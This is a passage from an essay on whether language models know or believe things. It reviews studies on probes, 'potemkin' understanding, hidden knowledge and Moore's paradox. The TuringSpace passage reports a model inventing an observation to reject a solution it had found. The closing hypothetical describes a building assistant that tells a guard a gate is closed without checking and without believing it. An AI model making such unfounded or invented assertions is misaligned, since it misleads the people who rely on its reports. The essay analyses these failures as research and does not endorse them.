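Reasoning seems to have brought the model's moves closer to its beliefs, although the beliefs became vaguer. But both the beliefs and the values in this calculation are estimates. The researchers estimated the beliefs with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity, in this case where the player was on the map, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. In situations the probes had not seen in training, they placed the player within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning, but only 60.8% afterwards. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model had lost track of the player. The second set of probes was applied at the end of the reasoning, where the model may not need to repeat the position because the map is still in the prompt.

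The values are a bigger problem, because the researchers inferred them by finding the ones that made the model's moves most likely, then used them to judge whether the moves made sense. The fit was also poor. The inferred values predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. If the moves became more regular after reasoning, the values would fit them better and the gap would shrink, even if the model made no better use of its beliefs.

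Other results in the study don't depend on the inferred values. Sometimes the model's preferred move changed from one of the best available to a worse one while it was reasoning. The researchers asked six questions about the state of the game around 161 of these changes, and in 66 cases all six answers stayed correct. In three other cases, the model correctly reported a wall in the direction it had chosen and still walked into it.

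These cases look like Mira's, but the researchers asked their questions separately from the move. A question such as "Is the cell to the left a wall?" directs the model to one part of the map. The model may have worked out the answer only because somebody asked, in which case the information was not available when it chose its move. Ben, who drove towards the closed bridge, already had the information and only needed a reminder.

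We could test this by copying the model's own correct report into its reasoning just before it moves. If the model stops walking into walls, the report supplied something that its earlier reasoning lacked. If it writes that the cell is a wall and goes left anyway, the information is present but doesn't guide the move. Neither result would require us to say that the model knew about the wall in one sense but not in another.

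In a related experiment, Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, it always switched to the suggested move. Even when the probability was 95% or more, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. But the suggestions directed the model to a particular move, whereas a report about a wall would only describe what is there.

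The researchers also edited the model's internal activity directly, at a point where a probe could read how settled its choice was. Pushing the activity in a direction associated with a certain move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push did. So reading something from a model's activity with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it there. A claim about what the model believes needs evidence that the state the probe reads affects what the model does.

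### Explaining a concept and using it

A language model can explain a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled the blank in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it also said that the word didn't rhyme. They call such failures *potemkins*, after the villages that were supposedly only painted fronts.

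Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers asked the model to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

The models' failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. Guessing would get half of the recognition questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate on those questions to make 1 equal to chance performance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got a little over a quarter of the answers wrong, while the 0.40 for producing examples means that they failed 40% of the time.

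Mancoridis and colleagues argue that definitions are a good test for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who wrongly thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly. If models can misunderstand concepts in other ways, a correct definition is weaker evidence that they understand the concept. The argument is sound, but it may overestimate people. Students like Ryle's, who can recite a law but not apply it, are familiar, and so are people like Mira. The researchers support their view with examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept would not make, but they didn't compare the models' failure rates with people's on the same tasks.

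A second test helps explain the failures. The researchers asked each model for an example of a concept, or for something that wasn't an example, and then asked it in a new conversation whether that output was an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did so in only about 2%, but it failed 39% of the tasks that asked for an example and 52% of the editing tasks.

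The two models may fail for different reasons. When GPT-4o rejects its own rhyme, it seems able to tell that the words don't rhyme but doesn't use this ability when it writes. DeepSeek-R1 usually approves what it wrote, so it may have learned a complete definition but only part of the concept. We could test this by asking each model to check its work against its own definition and then correct it. The work should improve a lot if the model has the concept but doesn't use it while writing, whereas a model with only part of the concept should approve its mistakes.

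All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current models. Newer models can show a related failure even when they check their work. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a test of whether models could spot definitions that the researchers had made false. In 78 cases, both of the models that reasoned before answering accepted a false definition that at least one of the others had rejected. Sometimes a model accepted a definition even though its reasoning had mentioned the problem that made the definition false.

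*TuringSpace* (November 2026) describes something similar in spatial puzzles of the kind websites use to block bots. In 36 attempts, a model worked out the correct solution in its reasoning and still rejected it. In 86% of these attempts, it made up an observation. Checking can't help if the model invents evidence for the answer it already has. Here the model knew the definition and found the solution, but did not accept it.

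### Facts that a model stores but doesn't state

A person may be unable to recall a name but recognise it at once when someone says it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar gap in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model about 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone's spouse is or which company makes a product, and collected 1,000 answers to each question.

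They defined knowledge of a question by how often a method scores a correct answer above an incorrect one, across all such pairs of these answers. They scored each answer in three ways: by how likely the model was to produce it, by asking the model whether it was true, and by using a probe on the model's internal activity. If the probe ranks the answers better than any method that uses only the model's output probabilities, the model has what they call *hidden knowledge*.

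One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine called the B58. The researchers paired each of two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four incorrect ones, which gives eight pairs. The model was more likely to produce the correct answer in only three pairs, because it strongly favoured "BMW". When the researchers asked it about each answer, it ranked the correct one higher in five. The probe did so in all eight, although the model hadn't written "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts.

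On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best other method, with 57% more for Gemma and 14% more for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked a correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced a correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues say the model knows the answer perfectly in these cases.

"Perfectly" is too strong for the ordinary sense of "knows". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, but gave it only a 46.5% chance of being correct. We wouldn't normally say someone knows who made the bus if the right answer is only her best guess. The probe may also have contributed to the result, because the researchers had trained it on other questions with marked answers. They made sure it couldn't have learned the tested facts from that training, so the information must come from the model. But this doesn't show that the model can use the information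 itself.

Later work on larger models gives a simpler explanation of many such cases. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a model as *encoding* a fact if it can usually fill in the missing part when given the passage leading up to that part. They count it as *knowing* the fact only if it usually answers all four questions about the fact correctly. Two questions follow the direction of the passage, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reverse it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

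GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% when they answered without reasoning first, and 11–12% when they could reason. They had the most trouble with rare facts and reverse questions, while rewording a question made no significant difference. Reverse questions were no harder than the others when the models only had to pick the answer from a list. So the models often seem to have stored a fact but can't recall it from the question.

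Calderon and colleagues suggest that models may often be able to express seemingly hidden knowledge in the right context. Kate, who went blank in her history exam, is a good comparison. If a model can complete a fact in its original passage but can't produce it in reply to a question, the fact is still there, but the model has only partial access to it.

Their experiment also helps distinguish stored facts from missing ones. Models built to reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. If reasoning only let them work out answers or guess better, we might expect a smaller difference, though a model that lacks one fact may also lack related facts that would help it work out the answer.

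Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning gives models access to answers that are otherwise practically unreachable, but that a false statement in the reasoning makes a false final answer more likely. Models don't always make the best use of reasoning unprompted. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that asking gpt-oss-20b to think step by step raised its recall by just over one percentage point on two sets of quiz questions, and that further training can improve a model's access to its stored knowledge.

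The researchers chose their definitions of "encoding" and "knowing" for their experiment, and both describe capacities. Encoding requires success in at least one suitable setting, and knowing requires success in every setting within a certain range. English speakers don't use "knows" for exactly either of these, so the distinction doesn't by itself show that the word has two senses. We allow that Kate knows the date although she can't produce it for a minute, but we might stop saying so if she could only ever produce it by reading the page up to the missing word.

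### "It's raining, but I don't believe it"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say, "It is raining, but I don't believe it is." Both halves could be true at once, since it can rain without my knowing. The usual explanation is that I present myself as believing it is raining when I assert it, and then deny that I do. The sentence wouldn't be absurd if I were only reading it aloud.

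The paradox concerns the link between saying something and believing it. A model that understood this link should be able to use it both to decide what a speaker may say and to work out what a speaker believes. Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 12 models and 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed" (*Assertion and Belief*, 2026). They added "but I don't believe that" to each statement and asked the models whether it made sense for a woman called Robin to say the result.

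Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. When Robin was reading the statement from a worksheet and then adding her own comment, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points for models that reasoned first and by 40 points for the same models without reasoning. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. Rewording the second half mostly made no difference, so the models had not just memorised one odd phrase.

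The researchers then described 12 situations that Robin might be in. In one part of the experiment, the models rated how likely she was to say various things in each situation. In another, they rated how likely each situation was, given what she had said. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway like Gendler's is safe but doesn't believe it. In the first part, most models rated her as likely to say that it isn't safe, and unlikely to say "It's safe, but I don't believe it." These ratings seem to reflect an assumption that people assert only what they believe. But in the second part, given that Robin had said "It's safe, but I don't believe it", many of the same models rated this situation as fairly likely.

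So what the models expected Robin to say didn't match what they inferred when she said it. The mismatch became more common when the models used reasoning. Depending on the model family, they considered the odd sentence possible in 27–58% of the situations where they had ruled it out before. The written reasoning suggests why, since Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about the paradox instead of reasoning about Robin, though they accept that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer.

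The mismatch may be less of a fault than it seems. If someone says, "It's safe, but I don't believe it," a listener has to make some sense of it. The listener could reasonably guess that the speaker has seen the inspection report and is still afraid, even if we wouldn't have expected her to put it that way. To test whether the models know the requirement but fail to apply it, researchers could show them their own earlier ratings before asking what Robin believes. If their answers then changed, they had probably failed to apply the requirement the first time.

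If language models have only learned a rule about Moore's sentences, they should do worse on similar cases that no well-known rule covers. To test this, researchers could invent a game in which raising a blue card means that you have seen the object yourself, and then describe a player who raises the card and says she was out of the room. A model that reasons about what an act commits someone to should label this as odd, even if its training data never described such a case.

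Even in that experiment, the model would be judging somebody else. Robin is a character in a question, so both parts of the study by Zheng and colleagues test what models say about assertion. But a model also makes assertions of its own whenever it answers a user. Suppose a model is helping to run a building, and a guard asks whether the side gate is closed. The model could check a sensor, but it tells the guard that the gate is closed without doing so. If we then ask the model how likely it thinks it is that the gate is closed, and it says 50%, it has told the guard something it didn't believe, even if it can explain Moore's paradox.
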